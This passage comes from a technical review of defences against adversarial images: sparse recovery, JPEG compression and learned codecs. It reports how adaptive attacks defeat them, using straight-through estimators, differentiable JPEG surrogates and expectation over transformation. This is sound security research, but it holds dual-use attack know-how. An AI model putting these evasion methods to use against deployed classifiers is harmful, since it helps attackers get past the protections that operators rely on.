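Recovery can still succeed when these conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. For the 16-pixel row, the one-dimensional DCT has c = 2, so 27ckt/n is 3.4 and 8ckt/n is exactly 1. Neither condition holds, yet the algorithm converges quickly. Uniqueness is easier to guarantee than convergence. At k = 40 and t = 1, 4ckt/n is 0.82, so an exactly sparse digit with one altered pixel can be separated into a sparse image and a one-pixel change in only one way. The proofs cover even the worst combination of picture and altered pixels, which an attacker who starts from a given digit may not be able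 to reach. But when the conditions fail, evidence for the defence has to come from experiments.

### Tests with existing attacks

Bafna and colleagues trained their classifiers on top-k projections so that a recovered image would resemble the training data. They tested two L0 attacks on small images. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) builds up a set of influential pixels and pushes them to extreme values. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel and repeatedly rules out the least important ones, until the attack needs all the pixels that remain.

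On Fashion-MNIST, JSMA with a budget of 30 pixels reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the recovery algorithm restored it to 83.1%. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and recovery raised it to 72.8%. For the Fashion-MNIST images, kt is 35 × 30 = 1,050, which exceeds n, so no theorem of this kind could explain the recovery on that dataset.

They also tested the defence on 700 ImageNet photographs that carried an adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker designed to make a network report a particular object. Photographs of that size are sparse block by block, so the algorithm processed them in blocks. The sticker is a harder case than scattered pixels because it can cover a whole block and leave none of the original content. In such a block, the algorithm can at most distort the sticker's pattern until the network no longer responds to it, which is different from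 the recovery the theorem describes. A reviewer noted large artifacts in the recovered examples and thought that an attacker might exploit them.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook ran a wider set of experiments with a similar framework, which they call compressive recovery defence. They trained their networks on both the original images and the top-k projections. The next table gives the accuracies for L0 attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset.

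| Dataset and attack | Average pixels changed | Clean | Attacked | After thresholding | After basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 15 | 98.8% | 0.9% | 84.2% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 17 | 98.8% | 56.5% | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 91.8% | 5.3% | 84.1% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 17 | 91.8% | 62.6% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 18 | 84.9% | 8.7% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
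| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 34 | 84.9% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 67.3% |

Thresholding did better than basis pursuit in five of the six cases and runs faster on large images. Dhaliwal and Hambrook acknowledge that these attacks change many more pixels than their theorems allow. They suggest that the isometry property may hold for most vectors even where it fails for some, and leave the analysis to later work. That would explain success against random damage well, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who can search for vectors where the property fails.

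For the one-pixel attack, they tried to meet the theory's conditions. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to 125 × 125 pixels, which allowed a larger k, and recovered 275 coefficients per colour channel. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and recovery raised it to 71.8%. But with c = 4 and one altered value per channel, 27ckt/n is 1.9, so this test also does not meet the main condition. The enlargement also helps less than it appears to, because it adds no detail, and 275 coefficients are still 27% of the 1,024 that describe a channel of the original picture.

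Their separate measurements of recovery error have the same problem. They added random values to between one and three pixels of MNIST digits and recovered k = 4 coefficients. The average error was 0.19, compared with a theoretical limit of about 10. But for k = 4 and t = 3, the main condition holds only if c is below 2.4, and the DCT's c is 4. In a similar test of basis pursuit, with k = t = 8, the average error was 5.1 and the calculated limit was about 386. That limit is too loose to be informative, since an entirely white 28 × 28 image has a length of only 28.

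### Bounds for small changes to every pixel

Dhaliwal and Hambrook extend the framework to L2 and L∞ budgets, where the perturbation can change many pixels. Only its size then distinguishes the perturbation from the image, so the theorems are weak.

For an L2 budget η, the triangle inequality improves the 6η error bound for basis pursuit to 2η. The recovered image and the clean image are each within η of the observed image, so they are at most 2η apart, whether or not the clean image is sparse. This is still twice the error bound for leaving the observed image unchanged.

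In practice the method's error can be smaller than its theoretical bound. Dhaliwal and Hambrook added a random amount between 0 and 1 to every pixel of MNIST digits, which produced noise with an average length of 16.2. The recovered coefficients had an average error of 8.2, while the theorem's bound was 97.

The L∞ bound of 6√k·η₂, where η₂ is the perturbation's largest coefficient, has a real, though narrow, range of use. If every pixel moves by η and the energy is spread perfectly evenly over the coefficients, each coefficient has size η, and the bound is below the error of an unrepaired image only when

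$$6\sqrt{k}\,\eta<\sqrt{n}\,\eta ,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\frac{n}{36}.$$

For a digit, this allows at most 21 coefficients. That limit assumes the perturbation is spread evenly over its coefficients, which is the most favourable case because the largest coefficient can't be smaller than the root-mean-square. If the perturbation has random signs, the largest of its 784 coefficients is typically about 3.3η, which lowers the limit on k to about two. If the attacker brightens the whole image, η₂ is 28η and the bound is never useful.

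Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The recovery method, a modified Dantzig selector, minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values while keeping each coefficient within η₂ of its observed value. It also limits how far any pixel may move, to keep the picture close to the original. Without that pixel limit, the solution is to subtract η₂ from the magnitude of every coefficient and set those smaller than η₂ to zero. Coefficients absent from the clean image then become zero, and the other k are wrong by at most 2η₂ each. The total error is at most 2√k·η₂, and the limit on k for an evenly spread perturbation rises from n/36 to n/4, or 196 coefficients for a digit. This guarantee is useful against unstructured noise, but it doesn't help when the attacker chooses a broad wave.

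The experiments follow the same order.

| Dataset | Clean | Carlini–Wagner L2 attack | After basis pursuit | L∞ attack | After the Dantzig selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 0.9% | 92.4% | 4.9% | 74.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 5.3% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 8.7% | 72.3% | 7.4% | 49.4% |

The L∞ attack, an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, changed pixels by up to 0.15 on the two small datasets and 0.015 on CIFAR-10. The recovery rates for L2 are high partly because the L2 attack searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, so its images tend to lie just across the classifier's boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation had a length of 0.12, or about half a grey level per value. Almost any further processing can push such an image back to the correct side, so a defence could achieve a recovery rate like this without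 offering any protection against an attacker who expects it.

*Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) describes a defence that chooses a recovery algorithm at each iteration based on the remaining error. It uses a multi-armed bandit method, which balances trying out options with repeating those that have worked. "Adaptive" in the title refers to this choice, not to the attacker. Against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, the paper reports lower accuracy than Dhaliwal and Hambrook's method on MNIST (86.5% compared with 92.4%) but higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 (75.5% compared with 72.3%).

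### Attacking the recovery step and the classifier together

In most of these tests, the attacker ignored the recovery step. The experiments support the claim in the abstract of Bafna and colleagues' preprint, which refers to a successful defence against "well known" L0 adversaries, but not the broader claim in the conference version, whose abstract says "worst-case" instead.

Bafna and colleagues considered attackers who know the algorithm, and proposed starting it from a random estimate instead of zero so that nobody could work backwards from a desired output. Dhaliwal and Hambrook repeat the suggestion, and add that reversing basis pursuit seems non-trivial because each recovery solves an optimisation problem. Both arguments are weak. Where the theorem applies, the influence of the starting estimate shrinks by the factor ρ on every pass, so after enough passes different starts give nearly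 the same picture, and the random start hides very little. An attacker also doesn't need to reverse the recovery, because knowing how small changes in the input affect the final label is enough.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) carried out the missing test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which re-examined thirteen published defences. They chose this one partly because few others address L0 attacks. Using Bafna and colleagues' code, they treated the recovery algorithm and the classifier as a single function and attacked it with Carlini and Wagner's existing L0 attack. Every step of the recovery passes on usable gradients, so they had no gradient masking to overcome.

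The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 altered pixels on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for a network with no defence, and Tramèr and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error. They used a faster version of the attack that tends to change more pixels than necessary, so the number needed may be lower. By this measure, the recovery step did not make the classifier more robust. The two figures come from different networks, but a defence that worked as the first experiments suggested would have produced a large difference between them.

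Before running any experiments, Tramèr and colleagues had reason to doubt the accuracy of more than 75% that Bafna and colleagues reported on MNIST with 55 altered pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown that altering 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to change which digit people see. If an attacker can do that, no algorithm can recover the original digit from the image, and high accuracy at 55 pixels is mostly evidence that the attack chose its pixels badly.

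This result contradicts none of the theorems, because the attack was far outside their conditions. The main guarantee requires 27ckt/n to be below 1, but with 15 altered pixels and k = 40 it is about 83.

Larger images alone also wouldn't guarantee that the defence preserves the label, because the theorem only concerns coefficients. We would still need to know that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within the recovery error. Ordinary networks don't have this stability, which is why adversarial examples exist.

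In the stylised digit 1, the coefficients outside the largest 40 have a combined length of about 1.1. The factor τ in the main bound is always greater than √3, so the theorem would permit a recovery error of 1.9 even under ideal conditions. The L2 perturbations that reduced Dhaliwal and Hambrook's MNIST network to 0.9% accuracy had an average length of 1.35. An attacker who can steer the recovery error in a chosen direction could therefore be able to change the label, even if the error stays within the theorem's bound.

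A reviewer of Bafna and colleagues' paper anticipated this in 2018. The reviewer recommended the work as a clever use of compressive sensing but warned that approximately recovering the coefficients doesn't imply a defence. After reading the response, the reviewer still expected that an attacker who knew the method could make the network fail, because the recovered image may contain small errors throughout, and such errors are known to be enough.

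Tramèr and colleagues argue that a defence needs a strong adaptive evaluation before anyone can credit it with robustness, but they don't claim that such techniques are worthless in every form. Adversarial training, which retrains a model on attacked images, is not an easy substitute when the attack has an L0 budget. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone fails against such attacks on MNIST and CIFAR. The paper proposes a different method and tests it with sparse-rs, a newer attack that finds damaging pixels by random search and so doesn't depend on gradients.

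## JPEG as a defence, against attackers who ignore it and attackers who allow for it

The sparse recovery method looked strong until Tramèr and colleagues attacked it together with the classifier. JPEG also looked strong at first. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups perturbed images to fool a network without JPEG, then compressed the images and found that the network often classified them correctly again. When attackers accounted for the compression in computing their perturbations, accuracy fell almost to zero.

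### Small perturbations disappear and larger ones survive

Nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files, and a perturbation almost certainly moves a picture out of the set of images that JPEG can produce. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) thought that compressing the picture again might bring it back into that set. They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the pictures at quality 75.

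| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| 1 grey level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 grey levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 grey levels | 9% | 17% |

Compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack when the budget was one grey level, but only 8 of 49 when it was ten. The size of the quantisation steps probably explains the difference. In the flat block considered earlier, an attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels could reach all but three coefficients at quality 50. Quality 75 halves the steps, so an attacker with a budget of 5 can reach at least as many, but one with a budget of one grey level still can't reach more than half of them.

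Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled its pixel values at random and added the result to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, from 23% without any processing, so the pattern of JPEG's changes matters as well as their size. The explanation about the set of JPEG images is less certain. The researchers had rescaled and cropped their photographs beforehand, so even the clean ones no longer belonged exactly to that set, and they say they don't yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations.

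Aydemir and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compressed each one until it differed from its uncompressed version by a chosen amount, instead of setting a quality number. They then classified the compressed pictures with Inception v3, another convolutional network. The table gives its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, with the compression errors converted from decibels to root-mean-square grey levels.

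| Error from JPEG | Budget of 5 grey levels | Budget of 10 | Budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| 7 grey levels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| 10 grey levels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| 14 grey levels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% |
| 18 grey levels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |

An attack with a budget of 20 moves the picture about 20 grey levels from the clean one, so compression that changes it by only 7 still leaves it at least 13 away. The best amount of compression therefore increases with the budget. But a defender has to choose the setting without knowing the budget, and heavy compression itself does damage when the perturbation is small.

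The same experiment included JPEG2000, a later format that applies wavelets to the whole picture and so has no block borders. At equal error, neither format was consistently better. JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six. When Aydemir and colleagues compressed the pictures as far as their software allowed, JPEG2000 did clearly better, with 63.4% accuracy compared with 47.5% at a budget of 5. Its files were also smaller, at about 5 kilobytes rather than 9 to 11.5. The paper doesn't report accuracy on compressed clean images, so we can't tell how much ordinary accuracy a defender would lose at those sizes.

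### The cost on clean images

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, tried to reduce that loss by retraining networks on compressed images, which they call vaccination. They retrained a small network separately at each of nine quality settings, from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks voted on nine compressed versions of every image, giving 81 votes per image.

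On CIFAR-10, a fast gradient sign attack of about 5 grey levels reduced the original network's accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and the vote raised it to 79.6%. On German traffic signs, an attack of about 20 grey levels reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 41.0%, and the vote raised it to 73.4%. The vote also raised clean accuracy slightly, to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on the traffic signs. But the attacker had aimed every perturbation at the original network, so part of the recovery came from using nine other networks.

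The group's next paper, *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018), measured the accuracy lost to compression on a much larger scale. It compressed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at nine settings and classified them with a ResNet-50 that had not trained on compressed images. The attacker had the network's weights but didn't know about the compression. The two sign-based attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 grey levels.

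| JPEG quality | Clean images | Carlini–Wagner L2 | Repeated sign steps | Single sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 75.6% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| 80 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| 70 | 73.6% | 73.1% | 59.5% | 48.0% |
| 60 | 73.0% | 72.5% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| 50 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 40 | 71.5% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
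| 30 | 70.1% | 69.6% | 62.5% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |

Compressing at quality 90 lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, quality 50 by about three and quality 20 by about eight. Stronger compression helps against the sign-based attacks but not against Carlini and Wagner's, where quality 100 already gives nearly all the protection while hardly changing the picture.

The Carlini–Wagner column therefore gives little evidence about frequencies. As in Dhaliwal and Hambrook's L2 tests, the perturbations were so short (0.25% of the image's length) that almost any processing could undo them. The repeated sign steps produced longer perturbations, about 5% of the image's length. Total variation denoising, which smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels, also worked against these, reaching 62.4% accuracy, with 69.1% on clean images. JPEG's clearest advantage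 was that it processed the images at least 22 times faster.

SHIELD extends plain JPEG by compressing each 8 × 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and by taking a majority vote among four networks, each retrained at one of those qualities. Das and colleagues report 72.1% accuracy on clean images, 65.6% after repeated sign steps and 59.3% after a single step, and they found SHIELD more accurate than any fixed quality under both attacks.

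Those SHIELD figures need a correction. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) found that the evaluation code also cropped every image to its centre, which the attacks had not taken into account. Their further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to the reported robustness. Cornelius noticed the error because his adversarial images fooled another implementation of SHIELD with the same settings but not the published one.

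### Attacking the network that is actually in use

Retraining makes results hard to interpret because the network changes as well as the images. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) separated the two effects. It compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other ways of cleaning an image, using ImageNet and a ResNet-50.

Guo, Rana and colleagues first attacked a network trained on ordinary images and cleaned the adversarial images before classification, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. They then retrained the network on cleaned images and tested it on the same adversarial images, and accuracy rose sharply. Finally, they made new adversarial images for the retrained network. The attacker still knew nothing about the cleaning step, but JPEG was now what they call a weak defence. Much of the earlier gain had evidently come from using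 adversarial images made for a different network.

Two other methods held up better in that last test. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture from a random selection of its pixels, and image quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from clean photographs. Networks that used these methods or random cropping classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly. Guo, Rana and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and hard to differentiate. A defence built on this reasoning is only as strong as the attacker's difficulty in computing a gradient.

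### Finding a gradient through the rounding step

JPEG masks gradients because its rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the gradient of the loss by that slope, so an attacker who differentiates through JPEG gets a gradient of zero at almost every input. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports an input gradient of exactly zero, measured at qualities 90, 75 and 50.

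*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* classes this as a shattered gradient, one that is missing or wrong because of a step that can't be differentiated. It proposes running the image through the real defence and substituting a similar, differentiable function only when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If g is the compression and f the loss computed from the network's output, the approximation is

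$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

The attacker compresses the current image, computes the gradient of the network alone at the compressed image, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed image. Researchers call this a straight-through estimator.

Treating JPEG as the identity function means treating rounding as if it had a slope of one. That slope is about right when a coefficient is large compared with its quantization step, because rounding then preserves small shifts on average. It is too high for the many high-frequency coefficients near zero.

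A smoother substitute for the rounding step can reflect that difference. If u is a coefficient divided by its quantisation step, one choice is

$$\operatorname{round}(u)+\big(u-\operatorname{round}(u)\big)^3 ,$$

which stays within 1/8 of the rounded value and has slope 3(u − round(u))². In the corner block compressed earlier, the coefficient of −43.5 with a step of 12 gives u = −3.62, and the slope there is 0.42. The slope is zero for a coefficient at an exact multiple of its step and rises to 0.75 midway between two multiples. The gradient therefore directs the attack towards coefficients that a small push can tip over.

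Shin and Song had proposed a differentiable version of JPEG in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017). According to Das and colleagues, they replaced the quantisation with a differentiable approximation and optimised each perturbation over several quality settings at once, so that it would survive whichever one the defender used. Das and colleagues note that Shin and Song reported only preliminary results on 1,000 images, and they thought it unclear whether the attack would work against SHIELD, which chooses qualities at random. Shin and Song's approximation nevertheless became a standard tool, and *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses it in place of steps that can't be differentiated.

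If the defender picks the JPEG quality setting at random, a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws and follow the average, a method called expectation over transformation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the straight-through estimator makes this work for discrete transformations such as JPEG too.

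The approximation should replace the real defence only in the gradient calculation. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that substituting it everywhere made the attack useless against one published defence and many times weaker against another. Running the real compression at every step tests whether the perturbation survives the actual rounding, and many steps along slightly wrong gradients can still add up to a successful perturbation.

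The paper tested nine defences from a 2018 conference, all presented as robust against attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven depended on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Guo, Rana and colleagues' transformations made the gradient harder to compute, but the paper still reported 0% accuracy for them under attack on ImageNet, using 1,000 images with a randomly chosen target label for each.

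*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists results that suggest a broken gradient. One-step attacks may do better than multi-step ones, or black-box attacks better than white-box ones. Random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. A larger budget may not raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited budget may not bring it to 100%. These signs can reveal a poor attack even when there is no defence. In Aydemir and colleagues' experiment, the uncompressed network's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 26.6% as the budget grew from 5 to 20 grey levels. An attacker allowed 20 levels could have used the 5-level perturbation, so the single-step attack used its larger budget poorly.

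### SHIELD against better-informed attackers

Cornelius and colleagues, who include several of SHIELD's original authors, tested it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. For the strongest, they used Shin and Song's approximation and averaged the outputs of all four networks over all four compression settings:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{M}\;\sum_{q\in\{20,40,60,80\}} f\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x,q),M\big).$$

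Here M runs over the four networks, and f is a network's list of scores for the possible labels. The average replaces the majority vote and the random choice of quality, neither of which has a useful gradient. The attack used projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. It targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, which is the hardest to reach. The researchers removed the accidental cropping.

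| What the attacker has | Accuracy | Images given the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The network design only | 38.1% | 0% |
| The design and JPEG settings, with four substitute networks | 21.4% | 0% |
| The JPEG settings and one of the four real networks | 20.3% | – |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

Knowing about the compression helped attackers even when they had no access to the real networks. An attacker who trained substitutes on compressed images reduced accuracy to 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for one who didn't know about JPEG. Neither could choose the resulting label, which an intruder might need to do to pass as a particular person in a system that checks identities.

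Cornelius and colleagues also trained the four networks separately instead of starting them all from the same weights. This made their weights less alike and reduced how often they chose the fully informed attacker's label from 64.3% to 48.9%, but their accuracy was still only 2.2%.

### JPEG in the *Keep It Real* experiments

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison on ImageNet in *Keep It Real*. They mainly studied learned codecs, which use neural networks to compress and restore an image, but they tested JPEG in the same way. They put compression in front of a ResNet-50 and used projected gradient descent to try to produce any wrong label. The main tests used the 50,000 validation images, although some of the attacks that needed more computation used fewer.

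All their attackers could compute gradients through the classifier, but they treated the compression differently. One ignored it, and another tried only to make the compressed picture differ as much as possible from its input. The others used the straight-through estimator, Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG, or a U-Net, an image-to-image network that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate the compression. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy, which was 70.3% on clean images after JPEG.

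| Attacker's treatment of JPEG | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 65.7% | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Maximises the compression error | 68.7% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| Straight-through estimator | 18.7% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Smooth version of JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| U-Net imitation | 5.2% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy is 60.8% if the attacker ignores JPEG and 0.24% under the strongest attack that allows for it. The network and the compression are the same in both cases, so the 60.8% is due much more to the attacker ignoring JPEG than to the classifier being robust. Even the simplest correction, treating compression as the identity function, reduces accuracy to 10%.

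The U-Net attack probably outperformed the attack using the smooth version of JPEG partly because it took 100 steps rather than 10. In a further test on 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues gave the direct attack 400 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.02% at 8/255. At 2/255, a quarter of that perturbation budget, accuracy was only 1.4%. A developer who stopped after ten steps with the smooth version would have reported a robust accuracy of 5.2%, about 250 times too high.

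The same paper shows how easily gradient masking can produce an impressive result. The group had earlier claimed that repeated compression strengthens the defence. It now tested that claim by varying how many rounds of compression the attacker included in the gradient calculation, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack.

| JPEG rounds in the defence | JPEG rounds in the attacker's gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
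|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 69.9% | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 69.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 71.5% | 5.5% |
| None | 25 | 80.6% | 78.9% |

An attacker who models all 50 rounds of JPEG barely lowers the accuracy, while one who models a single round reduces it to 7.1%. The classifier in the last row has no compression in front of it, and appears robust only because the attacker computed the gradient through 25 rounds of JPEG.

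The cubic substitute for rounding shows how a gradient can fade in this way. If a coefficient starts 0.375 of a step from the nearest multiple, the slope is 0.42 in the first round. That round moves the coefficient to about 0.05 of a step from the multiple, where the slope is only 0.008. The chain rule multiplies the slopes, so two rounds leave less than 1% of the original gradient, and further rounds leave almost nothing. The extra rounds do little for the defender, because a picture that JPEG has already compressed changes little when compressed again at the same setting.

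One round of compression also lowered clean accuracy in this test, from 80.6% to 71.5%. That is a larger drop than the ResNet-50 in Das and colleagues' experiment showed even at quality 20. The two experiments used different trained weights, and how much accuracy a network loses to compression depends on how it was trained.

### Attacks aimed at some other system

Tests with an unaware attacker are still relevant because somebody may reuse adversarial images made for another model, or attack a public copy of a network without knowing that a company compresses its inputs. Räber and colleagues' 60.8% is relevant to such cases. In Das and colleagues' experiment, light compression at quality 90 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.8 points and raised accuracy after repeated sign steps from 7.5% to 55.2%. A simple ensemble that used qualities 90, 80 and 70 came 16th out of more than 100 entries in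 a 2017 defence competition.

The protection JPEG gives depends heavily on the classifier. When Räber and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, JPEG left 74.8% accuracy on clean images but only 15.3% at 8/255 against an attacker who ignored the compression. The strongest adaptive attack reduced this to 0.04%. JPEG may protect the transformer less because it best preserves low frequencies, and Chen and colleagues found that perturbations against transformers act partly through these. But the two groups used different datasets, and nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference between the classifiers.

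Results are harder to interpret when images made to fool one network are tested on another. Das and colleagues created perturbations against a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v4 with JPEG in front. Accuracy was 71.0% after a single sign step, compared with 80.2% on clean images without JPEG. But they don't give Inception-v4's accuracy on the same attacked images without JPEG. Perturbations are often less effective against a network they weren't made for, so part of that 71.0% may not be due to compression.

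An attacker also doesn't need to know about a system's compression to produce a perturbation that survives it. The low-frequency boundary attack described earlier got past JPEG without using any information about it. Cornelius and colleagues add that the set of known defences is small enough for an attacker to try them all, and JPEG is an obvious first guess.

Some people now have good reason to make JPEG-resistant perturbations, because they use them to protect themselves. *MetaCloak-JPEG* aims to protect personal photographs from deepfake generators by adding perturbations that disrupt the generator's training. An ordinary JPEG copy could undo the perturbation, so the method sends gradients through the compression with a straight-through estimator. The paper reports nonzero gradients across the whole image at qualities 90 and 75, where standard rounding had given none.

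## Compression models that restore realistic detail

Attackers who account for JPEG compression defeat it as a defence on photographs and on screenshots of web shops, where *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a drop in accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3%. But JPEG exploits little about images beyond the fact that most of their cosine coefficients are small, and it doesn't restore the detail lost when a coefficient rounds to zero. A neural network trained on photographs can model them far more closely, so it might be a better defence.

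### How a learned codec invents detail

A learned codec has the same three stages as JPEG. An encoder network turns the image into an array of numbers called latents, the codec rounds them to integers, and a decoder network turns the integers back into an image. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes this as replacing the linear DCT with nonlinear transforms. A learned estimate of each integer's probability replaces JPEG's code tables. In the Hyperprior codec, a second network supplies part of that estimate by predicting how widely the latents vary in each part of the image.

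Training adjusts the networks together to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal D-\beta\,\mathcal R .$$

The first term estimates the number of bits. The distortion 𝒟 is the average difference between the decoded picture and the original. The realism ℛ is the negative of a statistical distance between the set of decoded pictures and the set of real pictures, so measuring it doesn't involve comparing a decoded picture with its original.

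Making a decoder's output more realistic can increase its distortion. Suppose the stored bits don't show whether a fine-texture coefficient was +a or −a, and both are equally likely. A decoder that minimises average squared error returns 0, which smooths the texture away and gives a squared error of a² every time. Real pictures never have a 0 there, so a realistic decoder has to choose +a or −a. The resulting texture looks natural, but the choice is wrong by 2a half the time, so the average squared error doubles to 2a².

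The HiFiC codec learns to invent such detail by training against a second network that learns to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones. Two later codecs, MRIC and CRDR, let the user adjust β, so one model can produce either plain or realistic reconstructions. Räber and colleagues used them to test whether realism makes compression harder to attack. They expected it to help because the invented detail might obscure the perturbation and because a natural-looking picture stays close to the classifier's training images.

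### CRDR under longer attacks

The next table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images when each image passes through CRDR before reaching the classifier. The attacker used projected gradient descent and computed gradients through both the codec and the classifier.

| Attack steps | Plain, 4/255 | Realistic, 4/255 | Plain, 8/255 | Realistic, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
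| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The realistic setting is better in every row. Its higher clean accuracy explains only part of this, because after 400 steps at 4/255 it keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the plain setting. With JPEG, accuracy fell to 0.3% after 400 steps at 4/255. So at small budgets, the better image model seems to make a better defence.

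Much of the apparent robustness disappears when the attack runs for more steps, though. Increasing the number from 10 to 400 removes nearly half of the realistic setting's accuracy at 4/255 and almost three quarters at 8/255. By then, accuracy at 4/255 has nearly levelled off, but at 8/255 the last doubling of steps still removed about an eighth of the remaining accuracy. Most of the study's other tests of realistic codecs used ten steps, so those results are probably much too favourable.

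MRIC allows the cleanest comparison because its realism setting changes the decoder but not the number of bits. Under a ten-step attack at 4/255, accuracy was 39.0% in the realistic setting and 26.7% in the plain one. If both settings decode the same bits, the same part of the perturbation survives encoding, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the decoder renders it and how the classifier responds. This fits the second of the two proposed mechanisms better than the first. Retraining the classifier on plain reconstructions would help check this, but the study used classifiers with standard pretrained weights.

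### How much of the gain is masking

Hyperprior's gradients are badly masked. Its accuracy was 79.2% both on clean images and after a 400-step attack at 8/255. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random noise, accuracy was 78.7%, so the real gradients were no more useful to an attacker than noise. An attack that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and one that took gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec reduced it to 0.02%.

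They give three reasons for thinking that CRDR is different:

- With a budget of 16/255, 400 steps reduce the realistic setting's accuracy to 1.3%. A larger budget gives the attacker more room but doesn't repair a useless gradient, so CRDR's gradients must carry some information.
- At 4/255, the codec's own gradients worked better than those of an imitation network, leaving 35.9% accuracy compared with 47.6%.
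- The loss varies about as irregularly around attacked images in both settings, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for the plain one and 0.32 for the realistic one.

This is decent evidence that masking doesn't account for most of the gap between the two settings, but much weaker evidence that the remaining 19.2% is real. The loss surface of the bare classifier had a standard deviation of 0.054, so CRDR makes the surface about six times as rough in either setting. At 16/255, the imitation network provided better gradients than the codec. The researchers also concede that some masking remains, since the best attack on repeated CRDR compression simulates fewer rounds than the defence uses.

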